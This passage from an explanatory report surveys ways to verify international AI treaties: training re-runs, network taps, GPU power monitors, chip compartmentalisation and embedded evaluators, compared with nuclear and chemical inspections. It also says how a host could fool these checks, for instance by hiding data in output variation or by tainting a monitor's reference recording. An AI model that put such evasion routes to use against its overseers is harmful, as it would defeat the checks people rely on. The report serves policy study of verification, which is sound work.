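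They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had cited an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training. The lower estimate covers the extra work during training but not the cost of producing the proofs, so the two aren't quite comparable.

The lower figure is also an estimate for a system no one has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years, and list 13 unsolved problems. Their design doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, models that use only some of their weights at a time, or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. They acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important for the most capable models.

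### Network taps and power sensors

The methods so far check work that a developer has declared. To find undeclared work in a known data centre, inspectors need evidence that the developer doesn't produce.

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each device would hash the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes. An optical splitter, in which two glass fibres touch, would give the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the host could confirm that the device sent only correct hashes. If the inspectors later challenged a hash, the host would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to examine.

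This design handles trust between the two sides better than most of the warhead instruments did. Each side supplies half of the inputs used to generate the device's random numbers, as in Sandia's TRIS. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, because each can check the other's with its own equipment. The parts that both must inspect are simple optical ones.

No one has yet built the complete device, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It would work only if data had no other way out of the building. The largest remaining gap is that a model's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and a host could hide information in the variation. Better methods of reproducing a model's output exactly would narrow this gap.

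Inspectors can also check a chip's work by measuring the electricity it draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical program learned what permitted work looked like, then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When it monitored the chip continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

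These are good results for a single chip and a small model of 168 million parameters, but if 100,000 chips each had a monitor that performed the same way, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is unreliable because it is based on only one false alarm, but the rate would have to be far lower before inspectors could investigate each alarm.

Kimpson compares the recording of permitted work to a warhead template, and the two share a weakness. When forbidden training took place during the reference recording, the monitor later missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, then test the monitor with work they knew to be forbidden. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have been harmless.

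Physically limiting the connections between chips could reduce the need for monitoring. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but small, separate groups of chips can answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each group of 128 chips fast internal connections but only a very slow connection to anything outside. The group could still produce text but could not take part efficiently in a large training run, and inspectors would not need access to the code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* develops a related idea, in which a developer proves that its work divides into separate compartments and so can't amount to training a leading model.

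### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Physical inspections were the exception, because inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They argue, correctly, that more access can often make up for missing technology, but the host then has to let outside inspectors into the places where it keeps its secrets.

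*Verifying International Agreements on AI* examines six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. It concludes that a state could probably evade the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems. The other three need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, since a few loyal conspirators might keep a secret.

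*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. The difficulty depends on what the agreement covers, because counting chips in a building is far easier than proving what data went into a model.

The 2026 experiments by Liu and Sharma and by Kimpson have improved the situation somewhat, but neither involved a leading model or a government determined to cheat.

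Baker, who also led the work on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argued in 2023 that the main problems of verifying an AI treaty can be solved because states overcame similar ones in nuclear arms control. Rough calculations suggested that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less. The strongest nuclear verification systems each grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors visited research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommended starting with a limited system for AI that states could quickly expand.

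The nuclear record supports this argument better on cost and access than on secrecy. Baker's conclusion assumes that someone first develops a secure way to inspect AI chips without revealing what the chips are doing. Nuclear laboratories have worked on the equivalent problem for decades, but no treaty has used an information barrier they developed.

### Where the older instruments are a good guide

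| | Chemical plant | Nuclear warhead | AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main secret | The firm's other chemicals and its process | The design | Weights, data and code |
| What the inspectors compare with | An approved library | A threshold or a trusted warhead | The developer's hashes, or a computing limit |
| What a pass leaves open | Chemicals missing from the library | Substitutes, or a false reference | Other runs and other copies |
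| Ways to settle a doubtful result | Open mode or an outside laboratory | A repeat measurement | A further re-run or wider disclosure |
| Experience | More than 100 sampling inspections | Demonstrations | Laboratory tests and designs |

Re-running part of the training resembles a template check, because both compare a new result with a stored one. The AI check is easier in some ways. A computer can repeat a calculation exactly if the developer has prepared for it, whereas two genuine warheads of the same type differ. The re-run also computes what the next checkpoint should be, so inspectors don't need a trusted reference model. They must still confirm that the run they are checking produced the model in use.

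A limit on the computing power used in training resembles an attribute, such as the 2 kg plutonium threshold in the AVNG system. It is easy to state and reveals little about the model, but it measures an input to training rather than the danger the model poses. The same number of calculations may also produce a more capable model each year as training methods improve, while plutonium's properties stay the same. Cankaya considers totals of computing power too coarse to detect secret development.

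AI has no real counterpart to the chemical schedules, because governments have not agreed on a list of forbidden capabilities. Inspectors also can't identify a capability by comparing its spectrum with a library, as they can with a chemical. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so inspectors might verify a test result and still not know whether the model was dangerous.

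Checking some rules would also require judgment. Cankaya imagines an agreement that bans using AI for fraud or covert political influence. No fixed program could reliably recognise every case, so AI systems in the isolated room would read the records and report only whether they had found a violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar for testing models. The AI system would then be the information barrier, and both sides would have to trust a device far more complicated than any that nuclear inspectors have accepted.

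The precedents help least with copying. A state that dismantles a warhead has one fewer, but a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep an identical copy elsewhere. Cankaya describes a way to prove that a particular machine is empty, in which inspectors fill its entire memory with random data and then demand random pieces of it back under a strict time limit. This could take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its disks. It is a better check than the OPCW has for erased hard drives, but it covers only the machines that inspectors test.

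### Objections and replies

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, which would let more groups break an agreement and make enforcement harder. Governments could lower the computing limit, but they would then have to monitor far more sites. Cankaya's design would at least keep detailed records that inspectors could re-examine under new rules, if the work ran on monitored chips.

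A developer could also train on chips that aren't monitored. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But training can be spread over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch quite small data centres. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for stolen or undeclared chips, as they do for undeclared nuclear sites.

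False alarms are a problem here as well. If a hash doesn't match, the host may have cheated, or a cosmic ray may have changed one bit in a computer's memory. Cankaya points out that a host could excuse real violations as malfunctions, but that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as a violation. The working paper proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, in which the host discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. It leaves the details open, and they may be harder to negotiate than the technology.

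*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the concern that monitoring could concentrate power or slow useful research. It suggests limiting the checks to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The limit would spare universities and small firms, but would become less useful if Koopmanschap and Barten are right.

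These arguments still concern hypothetical agreements. In a working paper, Cankaya supposes that the United States and China would seek one. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical method existed for checking developers' claims about training.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two leading AI developers have instead begun giving access to outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,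 although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An information barrier removes secrets before the inspector sees anything, whereas under these agreements the company removes them from the report afterwards. The closest precedent is running an instrument in open mode at a chemical plant and then letting the firm review the draft report. Someone with this access can follow up an odd result or ask an engineer to explain it, which isn't possible with a device that shows only a red or green light.

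In return, the company has to rely on the assessors' discretion, because it can't make them forget what they learned. Readers of the reports also have to trust that the redactions cover only genuine secrets. A company can accept these terms with a nonprofit it has chosen. A government that admitted a rival's experts on the same terms would give them the knowledge that an information barrier is meant to withhold.
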